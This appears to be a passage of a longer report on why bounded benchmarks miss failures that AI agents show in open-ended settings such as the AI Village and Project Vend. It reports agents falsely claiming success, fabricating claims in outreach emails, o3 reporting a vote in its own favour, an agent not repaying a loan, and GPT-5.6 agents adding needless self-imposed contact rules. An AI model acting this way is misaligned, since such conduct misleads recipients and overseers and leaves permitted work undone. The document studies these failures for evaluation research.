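Most benchmarks would miss this failure because they start every task with an empty memory, so the agent has no old project to return to. An evaluator could test for it in an afternoon by giving the agent a new task along with notes from a finished one, then checking which it works on. Repeating the test with the old to-do items deleted would show whether they caused the drift.

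### False claims of victory

No agent won a game that week, but two claimed they had. Claude Opus 4.1 reported finishing Mahjong Solitaire without ever having matched a pair of tiles. Claude Opus 4 reported completing Minesweeper and flagging all ten mines, but it had flagged only four, and the on-screen counter showed six left.

Poor vision explains some of this. Opus 4 had earlier claimed to have sold twice as much merchandise as it really had, apparently because it misread its sales page. But Binksmith notes that agents seemed to imagine success much more often than failure, and misreading alone might produce mistakes in both directions. Nobody counted the mistakes, though. The imbalance could also arise without any intention to deceive, because an agent that wrongly thinks it has lost will probably keep playing and discover its mistake, while one that wrongly thinks it has won will stop.

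Other claims were unrelated to vision. For example, Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot.

One of these claims got into the Village's official history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline summary for the games contest and named Opus 4.1 as the likely winner, based on the false claim that Opus 4.1 had finished Mahjong Solitaire. Anyone who relied on the timeline without checking the run would repeat the error.

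False reports are the easiest of the Village's failures to study with bounded tasks. A benchmark's verifier already checks whether the agent succeeded, so evaluators only need to compare that result with the agent's final message. Many benchmarks record the failure but don't assess what the agent said about it.

### Three hundred emails

In autumn 2025, the agents had to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and then to create a popular daily puzzle game. For the first goal they built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and for the second a copy of the *New York Times* game Connections. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude agents tried to promote them. They tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements, and only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents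 had also made up most of the addresses.

One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and turned both down. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". The claim became more exaggerated over dozens of emails, until Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world. Opus 4.1 had received one of the refusals itself, and its notes contained both the refusal and Sonnet's more flattering version.

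The agents made things up in their emails about the puzzle game even though they had no misleading message to start from, so errors that pass between agents can't be the whole explanation. Most agents began accurately but started making false claims after five to ten emails. They described teachers who used the game in class, quoted testimonials from people who didn't exist, and invented numbers of players. They may have been trying to make each email a little more persuasive than the last, or they may have treated their own earlier emails as evidence.

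Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, and Tekofsky half-seriously names it the most honest agent so far. But the Claude agents were starting to make false claims after about seven emails, so Gemini might have done the same if it had continued. GPT-5 also sent seven emails and made similar false claims.

A task that required one email would probably not have revealed the problem. A longer task could have, for example by having an agent write 30 emails and checking each against a file of known facts. That task would still be bounded, with a clear pass mark.

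Building a test for whether the recipients mind is much harder. When the organisers asked for acts of kindness over the holidays, the agents sent strangers thank-you emails, which some recipients experienced as spam. A benchmark designer could easily have awarded points for those emails. The organisers also had to stop agents from unintentionally misleading participants in their experiment about payment and ethics board approval.

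The Village now requires agents to get approval before contacting people who haven't written to them first. The organisers approve a message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. They introduced this rule because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it.

### Looking for intent

When Tekofsky wrote about the emails, the organisers had watched 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and hadn't noticed any model say it intended to lie and then do so. They later had 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning reviewed for signs of deliberate deception, and found 64 cases in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did, for instance by reporting a fake web address or an action it hadn't taken.

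That is about one case for every 1,700 summaries, but it isn't a rate of lying. Most summaries probably come from moments when the agent had no reason to lie, and a summary can leave out the relevant thought. The count also excludes false statements where the agent gave no sign of intent, and most of the false claims in the emails seem to be of this kind.

Those cases are hard to classify because an agent can produce a falsehood without lying at any particular step. When o3 couldn't find the data it needed, it often made up plausible values and initially treated them as placeholders. When it later shortened its notes, it seems to have lost the warning that the data was fake, and it then passed the data on as fact.

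Sonnet 3.7's invented player numbers are more suspicious. The only explanation in its reasoning summary was that it wanted "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which doesn't show whether it realised the numbers were false. In another case, viewers asked o3 for the result of a vote on whether it should remain leader of the event. o3 reported a result in its own favour without checking, and Sonnet 3.7 then found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3.

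A false claim misleads the charity that receives it, whatever the agent intended. Intent matters more to developers, because better memory might stop an agent from forgetting that its data is fake but wouldn't stop one that disregards that fact. Developers could check for forgetting by asking the agent, just before it writes the next email, what Heifer had replied. If it answers correctly and then writes that Heifer has adopted the tool, forgetting can't be the cause.

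### Comparing early and late models

Tekofsky reports that the models improved greatly during 2025. o3 regularly made up resources and abandoned its goals, while GPT-5.2 did neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro often expressed despair and gave up, but Gemini 3 Pro kept working after setbacks. Opus 4.5 worked at almost twice the pace of Sonnet 3.7. It played 15 chess matches and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet completed eight of each.

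The newer models were probably better, but it's hard to say by how much. GPT-5.2 joined after the middle of November, so the organisers had less than two months to see it fail, but had watched o3 for much longer. The match and exhibit counts measure speed, not quality. Agents in late 2025 also still drifted from their goals. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post by an outside observer, describes how the agents spent much of a November week debugging code, apparently from the poverty project, when their goal was to write newsletters and take part in discussions with other bloggers. When a commenter hinted that a line of poetry would soon be important, Opus 4.5, one of the agents in the Village at the time, saved the quotation in its notes and marked it as critical.

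Some of the newer models also seemed to think their surroundings weren't real. Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as the last day of 2025 "in this simulation". In the simulated vending business, agents sometimes used such beliefs to excuse bad conduct. The Village's agents deal with real people, whom they could harm if they used the same excuse.

The Village has only one copy of each model, and each copy has its own long history. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place and recorded the results in its notes as software bugs, which led it to expect more bugs. It spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. The organisers later told it to assume that such errors were its own, and it did better for a while. But as it repeatedly rewrote its notes, the instruction lost its meaning and the old habit returned. A new copy of the same model might never have developed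 the habit, and the only way to find out would be to run more copies.

Results in the merchandise contest also depended heavily on the graphical interface. An agent that can't reliably click a button will look bad at running a shop, even if it could run one through text commands. Binksmith describes a partial check on the scaffold, in which the organisers added a second copy of Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two. This was an informal comparison of one fairly late model, so it provides little evidence about models that struggled more with the screen.

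Agents may also do better alone than the Village's record suggests. o3's made-up contact list wasted other agents' time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints led others to doubt their own computers. In a few trials, the organisers gave a single agent one of the Village's goals, and it was typically about as effective as the whole group.

### The Village in 2026

In spring 2026, the organisers repeated the charity goal with newer models and a similar number of hours. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. They produced several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, which the organisers found more impressive than the previous year's work. But viewers could no longer join the chat, an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty, and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. Sonnet 3.7 had gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 gained about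 ten.

The second event had a similar result. In June, the agents had a $1,000 budget and a week of help from an experienced organiser. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), an AI-written summary. The human organiser signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening, so even a large turnout would have been partly her achievement. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its first cue because it was updating its memory. When a guest held up a coat hanger to the camera, three agents confidently gave three different wrong answers about what it was. An ordinary image test could reveal the misidentification, but the slow reply would matter little in a test where nobody was waiting.

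The money and the attendance both depended on how interested people were, so neither result shows that the models had got worse. The logs are better evidence that some old problems had continued. In January, when the agents had to elect a leader, all the GPT agents built infrastructure for the election instead. AI Village also reports that Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for AI agents, which had 36 other writers. The comments had no obvious connection to raising money.

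Claude Opus 4.6 harmed someone more directly when it borrowed play money on a prediction market and decided not to repay it, as floomf2653 mentions in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. According to the title of an account listed by AI Digest, the lender was a stranger and the agent bet the money on tennis. An evaluator could easily write a bounded test with a simulated lender, but an agent might treat a simulated person differently from a real one. It might also treat play money differently from real money, so this case is only weak evidence about how Opus 4.6 would handle a real-money debt.

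Other agents can sometimes correct a false belief as well as spread one. By June, Gemini 2.5 Pro had become convinced that an adversary was operating through its computer, and the organisers asked the rest of the Village to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* says Gemini recovered in nine minutes, and AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) adds that it ran network tests that disproved its theory. A year earlier, viewers had repeatedly told four agents that their contact list didn't exist, but failed to persuade them. Gemini may have been easier to correct because it had better helpers, or because it could test its belief itself.

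By August, the Village had 27 agents. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* describes a new problem, almost the opposite of the 300 emails. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had started to set themselves stricter limits on contacting others than the organisers had asked for. One of them, Luna, had the goal of reaching out to other AI agents but filled its notes with rules about not bothering anyone. The post also reports that agents still often accepted instructions from one another for no clear reason, although Sonnet 4.6 refused to help another agent impose a made-up performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The post acknowledges that it picks examples resembling OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, so it can't show how common any of this was.

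### Project Vend's first shop

The Village's agents change goals too often to learn much about any one job. Project Vend began in 2025 with one shop and an agent called Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on the company's Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* credits Claudius with finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialty foods, and starting to take advance orders. But Claudius sold goods below cost and was too generous with discounts, and the shop lost money over time. Staff persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

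Claudius might well have passed a simple bounded task that tested whether it knew not to sell something for less than it cost. But in the shop, the cost was in one place and the friendly customer who wanted a discount was in another, and Claudius had to connect the two every time.

### The second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs then upgraded the shop. They switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They also gave it software for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering goods. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, according to Anthropic.

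Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. A second agent, which designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts, also worked well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

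Seymour Cash, the agent that Anthropic appointed as chief executive, was less useful. Its job was to set targets and stop Claudius from giving things away. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable despite Seymour. The two agents, which ran on the same underlying model, sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

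Seymour's accounts weren't reliable either. In one message it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. Any arithmetic test could reveal this kind of mistake, and a calculator could prevent it.

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better models, because Anthropic changed the tools, the instructions and the model during the same period, with no clear boundary between the two phases. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have made the shop more profitable even with the old model.

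### What customers talked the agents into

Some staff had moved on to other tricks. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour responded enthusiastically and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius accepted an employee's claim, made without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir, a member of staff, was now the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to step in. Other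 employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius for less than the market price.

Anthropic suspects that the models made many of these mistakes because they were trained to be helpful, and so made business decisions as a friend would. That would explain the discounts, and perhaps the readiness to believe whatever customers said. It less obviously explains the onion contract, because a helpful friend who knew the law would have mentioned it.

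Once someone has discovered a trick, an evaluator can turn it into a bounded task. For example, a scripted customer could claim to speak for 50 colleagues, and the verifier could check whether the agent asks for proof. The onion contract is harder to reproduce fairly because Claudius and Seymour had to notice for themselves that there was a legal question to ask. A model might answer correctly when asked directly whether onion futures are legal, so a test that hints at the problem would be easier than the original situation.

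Scripted customers would also try only the tricks their designers had thought of, while Anthropic's staff kept inventing new ones for months. When the staff began to lose interest, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the old and new versions of the shop in their newsroom, and the reporters found new ways to get things for free.

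## What a few runs can show

Most of what the AI Village and Project Vend revealed happened only once. The Village has one copy of each model, and Claudius ran one business. Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", because agents might behave quite differently in another run. How much one run can show depends on the question.

### Average, best-case and every-time success

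Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task each time it tries, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. Write p for that chance and n for the number of attempts. Over ten attempts, the same agent can look almost perfect or very unreliable:

| Quantity | Formula | p = 0.8, n = 10 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | p | 80% | Will the next attempt work? |
| At least one success | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | Over 99.9999% | Can the agent do this at all if it keeps trying? |
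| Success every time | pⁿ | About 11% | Can someone leave the agent to do this ten times without checking? |

(Here n counts whole attempts. In the earlier discussion of error compounding, it counted the steps within one attempt.)

A customer who asks once should care about the average success rate. A spammer who can keep submitting an app needs only one approval, while a shop owner who lets an agent pay ten suppliers needs all ten payments to succeed. Retrying helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Apple's approval shows that for an app, but a person with ten AI-written papers would need an expert to tell which, if any, is good.

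A benchmark average also doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Three models were each tested in two scaffolds and at two randomness settings, with ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks in every combination. The model DeepSWE-preview, running in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If its chance had been 34.4% on every task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts, and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. Some tasks were easy for this agent and others almost impossible, so retrying helped less than the average suggests.

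Retrying can also help more on some parts of a benchmark than on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analytical tasks. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2% of them and all three times on 31.2%. In another group of 18 tasks, it never succeeded.

Published figures for every-time success aren't always comparable, because researchers estimate them in different ways. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, uses the formula pⁿ, where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts in a row. An agent that passed a task in 10 of 20 attempts would have a 3.1% chance of passing five times in a row. Bjarnason and colleagues instead calculate how often five of the recorded attempts, chosen at random, would all be successes, which gives 1.6%. The first method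 overstates every-time success on average, and by more when there are fewer runs.

### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench has agents handle customer service requests. The paper used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

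Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tools fail. From the results they calculated three scores, whose average is the overall reliability score:

- Consistency measures whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs.
- Robustness measures whether performance holds up when the wording, data format or tools change.
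- Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents usually coped when tools failed, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they weren't noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Users need models to do this if they want to check only the doubtful answers.

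One part of the consistency score can make progress look like a decline. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1, so a model that improves from no successes to three drops from 1 to 0.04. This measure makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it probably doesn't explain most of the lag.

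The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and other ways of combining the measures could produce different results. Both benchmarks also consist of bounded tasks. GAIA is less structured and showed less improvement, which may mean that reliability is harder to achieve on open-ended work. Rabanser and colleagues note that other differences between the benchmarks, such as difficulty, could also explain the smaller improvement.

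### What one or two runs can prove

A confidence limit bounds the success rates that a result leaves plausible. The usual 95% standard rules out any rate that has less than a 5% chance of producing a result at least as extreme. By that standard, one success in one run rules out only success rates below 5%.

For two failures in two runs, the limit is the rate at which two failures would happen 5% of the time:

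(1 − p)² = 0.05

p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

The agent might still succeed as often as 78% of the time. The same method gives the other limits in this table:

| Result | One-sided 95% limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | At least 5% |
| No success in 2 runs | At most 78% |
| No success in 10 runs | At most 26% |
| 10 successes in 10 runs | At least 74% |
| 59 successes in 59 runs | At least 95% |

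A 5% success rate was enough to justify the warning to Apple, because a spammer who submitted 1,000 apps at that rate would get about 50 into the store. A customer who wanted one app would need a much higher success rate.

Even an existence proof requires a correct account of what the agent did. In the AI Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. Those games prove that the agents could find and use such a program, but not that they could play chess well themselves.

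Failures prove much less. In the shadow evaluations, experts rejected two AI-written papers. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 collaborators to estimate the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", and the median answer was 30%. If each paper had a 30% chance and the results were independent, both would be rejected 49% of the time, so the rejections alone are only weak evidence against the forecast.

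The logs are stronger evidence than the verdicts. Agents dropped ideas after weak tests in both main runs, and similar problems appeared in the rerun with another model. The recurrence makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but it can't show that the same agents would fail on every research question.

### Why a few runs can't rank models

Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, and each gets a single run. The better agent will come out ahead 40% of the time, tie 50% of the time, and come out behind 10% of the time. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations aren't useful for comparing the accuracy of models.

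Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks have a milder version of the same problem. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated an evaluation ten times, the highest and lowest scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the agent. Setting the model to always output its most likely next word didn't remove the variation, because small differences in computation still made the runs diverge.

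The standard deviation in these tests was typically about 1.5 points, so two single-run scores for equally good agents could easily differ by 4 points by chance. If evaluators averaged ten runs for each agent, that difference would fall to about 1.3 points.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't show how an agent would do on different ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a larger pool and runs each one N times, the variance of the average score is

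(B + W/N) / M

Here B is the variance of the agent's success rate across tasks, and W is the variance of a single run's result, averaged over tasks. More runs per task reduce only the W term, while more tasks reduce both.

In their example, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, so its average is 35%. B, the variance between tasks, is 0.0675, and W, the average variance between runs of the same task, is 0.16. With 500 attempts, an evaluator could try 500 tasks once each, for a standard error of 2.1 points, or 50 tasks ten times each, for a standard error of 4.1 points. With only two tasks, the standard error would be about 18 points even after unlimited runs. Trying more tasks gives a better estimate of the average, but only repeated runs can show whether the agent succeeds every time.

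These formulas assume that the tasks are a random sample. If researchers choose two questions because they are interesting, the sample isn't random, and more runs won't correct for that.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

A result may depend as much on the scaffold, the software around the model, as on the model itself. Live Science reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's neutral scaffold and 99.9% with a specialised one. The higher score shows what Astra can do with a scaffold that suits it, but not whether the scaffold helped Astra use a skill it already had or did part of the task itself.

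The scaffold can also change how models compare with one another. These are two of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, with average scores from ten runs at each model's recommended settings:

| Model | Score in nano-agent | Score in R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 is 32 points ahead of DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold and half a point ahead in the other. The half-point lead is well within the noise. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there.

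Open-ended evaluations usually test a model in only one scaffold, so a poor fit between the two can look like a lack of ability. The AI Village retired Grok 4 because it couldn't work out how to call the Village's tools. Kirgis and colleagues dropped GPT-5.3 Codex after a pilot because it couldn't use OpenClaw effectively. Neither case shows how well the model would have pursued the goal with tools it could use.

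To separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, evaluators need to run each model in each scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues changed both when they repeated one of their experiments. The first agent had underspent and the new one overspent, but the rerun can't show which change caused the difference.

### A changing internet

An agent with internet access can use whatever is online at the time of the run. If it completes a difficult programming job, it may be a good engineer or it may have found someone else's solution, and only engineering skill would help it with a new problem. Kapoor and colleagues point out that more solutions and hints keep appearing online, which favours agents tested later.

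Questions from unpublished research avoid this problem until the research is published. The personality study has since been published, so a new agent given the same question could look up the answer.

### Choices made by evaluators

The pass mark that benchmark designers choose can affect how models rank. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts an attempt as a pass if it scores at least 0.75, and ranks models by how often they pass all three attempts. It also repeats the ranking with other pass marks. With a pass mark of 0.80, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.93 (1 would mean the same order). At 0.90 it was 0.74, which means that about 13% of pairs of models changed places, if there were no ties. The designers could measure this effect because they had recorded every score and only had to apply a new pass mark.

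Evaluators of an open-ended run make many more choices, and they can't repeat the run to test most of them. For example, Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents an extra day and had them rewrite papers that were too hard to read. Both decisions probably helped the agents. Another team might have graded the first drafts or allowed another month.

They also had to decide what counted as misconduct. They reported no significant reward hacking, which they defined as misleading the reviewers to earn a better grade. Some collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was similar, but the definition excluded it. With a broader definition, the same log could support a different finding about the agent's conduct.

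The graders may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers. They were also coauthors of the evaluation, and one member of its core team had helped write the original TabPFN paper. METR avoided part of this problem in its SWE-bench study by hiding whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Hiding authorship is harder in a shadow evaluation, because the graders would recognise their own paper. Evaluators could ask a second human team to answer the same question and mix its paper with the agent's, but this would cost far more, and the writing style might still reveal which paper the AI wrote.

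### Remedies and what they cost

Repeated runs are the most direct way to learn how often an agent succeeds, but they're expensive. At $3,000 each, 59 attempts at one research question could cost $177,000 in model fees, plus the cost of having experts read the papers. Fixed simulators make repetition easier and give every agent the same market, but they leave out the inventive customers who caused so much trouble in Project Vend.

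Rubrics for open problems, such as the scientists' conditions in *Into the Unknown*, give graders less freedom because everyone can see the standard in advance. But a dull paper can still score well, and a good approach that the rubric's writers didn't expect may lose marks.

Recording predictions before a run makes it harder for evaluators to claim afterward that they expected the result. In the survey by Kirgis and colleagues, 10 of 12 collaborators correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Seven of 11 expected the agents to select results that made their findings look better, but the log analysis found no sign of this. The prediction about selecting results was more informative because it could clearly turn out wrong. Almost any disappointing run would have confirmed the prediction about shortcuts, since the term covered everything from running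 small experiments to handing the reasoning to a person.

Evaluators can't predict something they haven't thought of, such as the invented phone number in the iPhone app experiment. They can still report such discoveries, as long as they make clear that they weren't looking for them. A new run could then test how often it happens.

Released logs let other people look for failures that the original team missed or didn't want to see. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than unexpected ones. But publishing a log can spoil the task for later agents or expose other people's unpublished work. The team withheld the detailed logs and the AI-written paper for one of its two questions because the original human paper wasn't yet public.

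Collaborators who disagree can challenge both the design and the interpretation of a study. Kirgis and colleagues had different expectations about AI progress, and their paper reports their disagreement over why the agents failed. They have also invited critics to join adversarial collaborations, in which people with opposing views design a study together. Such a study is most useful if both sides agree beforehand on which results would change their minds. Agreeing on this takes time, and they may have to settle for a narrower question than either side wanted.

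## What the gap changes in forecasts and decisions

People who forecast the effects of AI, or decide whether to release or use a model, have to rely on benchmark scores and a few longer runs. Even two tests of paid work can give very different impressions. Professionals judged GPT-5.5's work on one set of office tasks at least as good as an expert's 84.9% of the time, while graders accepted 6.3% of what it produced on a set of freelance projects.

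### Two tests of paid work

The office tasks come from GDPval. To build it, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work, and had experts devise 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote. According to Gizmodo, professionals from the same field then compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

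The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties, not the share of work it can do. Two equally good professionals compared with each other would each score 50% if they never tied. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, so it won more than twice as often as it lost. The score also treats every loss alike, whether the AI's spreadsheet was slightly less clear or would have lost the company a client.

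The freelance projects make up the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of past work, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The agent gets the brief and the input files, and graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

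The table draws on the comparison by Brand and Burnham in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), with newer scores added:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts | 240, nearly all real past projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphics |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
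| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5's GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI published no GDPval score with GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still ranks new models on the tasks. In November its top three were within ten rating points of one another, each with a margin of error of more than twenty points. Those ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show how often the newest ones beat a professional.

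Claude Fable 5 has the best RLI score, at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) gives the score as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The first figure would match 38 of all 240 projects, and the second would match 37 of the 230 private projects.

### What else could explain the difference

RLI projects are bounded, as GDPval tasks are. Each has a written brief, all the necessary files and a clear end. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required talking to people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. RLI briefs leave more to taste than GDPval's, and one asks for an animated advertisement that builds trust in a tree-care company. But this difference in open-endedness can explain only part of a gap this large.

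The kind of output probably matters more. GDPval mostly requires documents, which language models are good at, while the RLI requires things that have to look or sound right. One RLI project involves five animations and a 3D model of some earbuds, and another involves a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". Brand and Burnham note that AI is generally weaker at this kind of work than at text.

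RLI projects also take people about four times as long, but length doesn't seem to be why agents fail at them. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a professional, success rates were level or slightly higher for longer projects. Agents couldn't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. A METR-style time horizon therefore fits the RLI badly, because it requires success rates to fall as tasks take people longer.

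Better tools may also explain some of the rise in scores. The first RLI tests gave an agent one hour and little of the relevant software. Some agents used a Linux desktop, which doesn't run Photoshop, so they had to use a less capable program. The latest tests allow 24 hours, supply more than 30 applications, and add a second agent that criticises the work and sends it back. Better tools alone aren't enough, since Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier upgrade. But the models and the scaffold changed together, so it's unclear how much of the rise to 15.8% came from each.

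The graders may also apply different standards. Brand and Burnham couldn't establish whether GDPval's experts judged the work as paying customers would or were swayed by its appearance. Mazeika and colleagues report that RLI graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but two graders who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything.

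Researchers could separate some of these explanations by comparing similar jobs across the two tests. GDPval includes a few visual tasks, such as drawing a stage plan for a touring band, and the RLI includes data analysis. If the same agent, judged by the same graders, did well on data analysis and badly on visual work in both tests, the type of output would explain most of the gap.

### From scores to forecasts

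The RLI's best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. When it will reach 50% depends on how it grows. If the score keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each month, it will take about 21 months. If the score keeps multiplying by the same factor each month, it will take five. If the odds of success keep multiplying by the same factor, which prevents the score from passing 100%, it will take about seven. Two scores aren't enough to tell which pattern is right. Part of the rise also came from better scaffolds, and those same improvements can't raise the score again.

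Progress on written work looks smoother. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks and describes progress as broad and continuous. The study included only tasks that a language model could attempt, so its finding may not apply to 3D design or to jobs that depend on dealing with people.

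An employer also needs to know how often an AI attempt would pay for itself. Suppose an employer spends $50 on an attempt before hiring a freelancer for $200, the median price of an RLI project. With a 15.8% chance of success, the attempt saves an average of $31.60, so the employer loses money on average, even before counting the time spent checking the result. The attempt saves money on average only if the freelancer would charge more than about $316.

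If the client could narrow the projects in advance to a fifth that included every success, the chance of success on those would be 79%, and each $50 attempt would save $158 on average. Knowing which jobs an agent can do is therefore worth a great deal, but an average score doesn't identify those jobs. The RLI's measure of potential savings leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it shows what a client would save by knowing in advance which attempts would succeed.

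Checking the work can't simply be left to another model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them, and adjusted it until it matched human graders on earlier models. It then overrated the newer ones:

| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A forecaster could rely on the judge to tell which of two models is better, but would greatly overestimate how much work either could take over. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied a malformed 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, along with an attractive picture it had made with an image generator. A judge would have to open the 3D model to notice that the picture didn't come from it.

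Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to bring real usefulness, mostly as help with isolated tasks. They think that even if models achieved near-perfect scores, workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski notes that OpenAI presented GDPval as a possible leading indicator of automation, but that its scores had risen much faster than anything visible in productivity statistics. Productivity figures lag because companies take time to reorganise, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the scores were misleading.

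### The bottleneck in AI research

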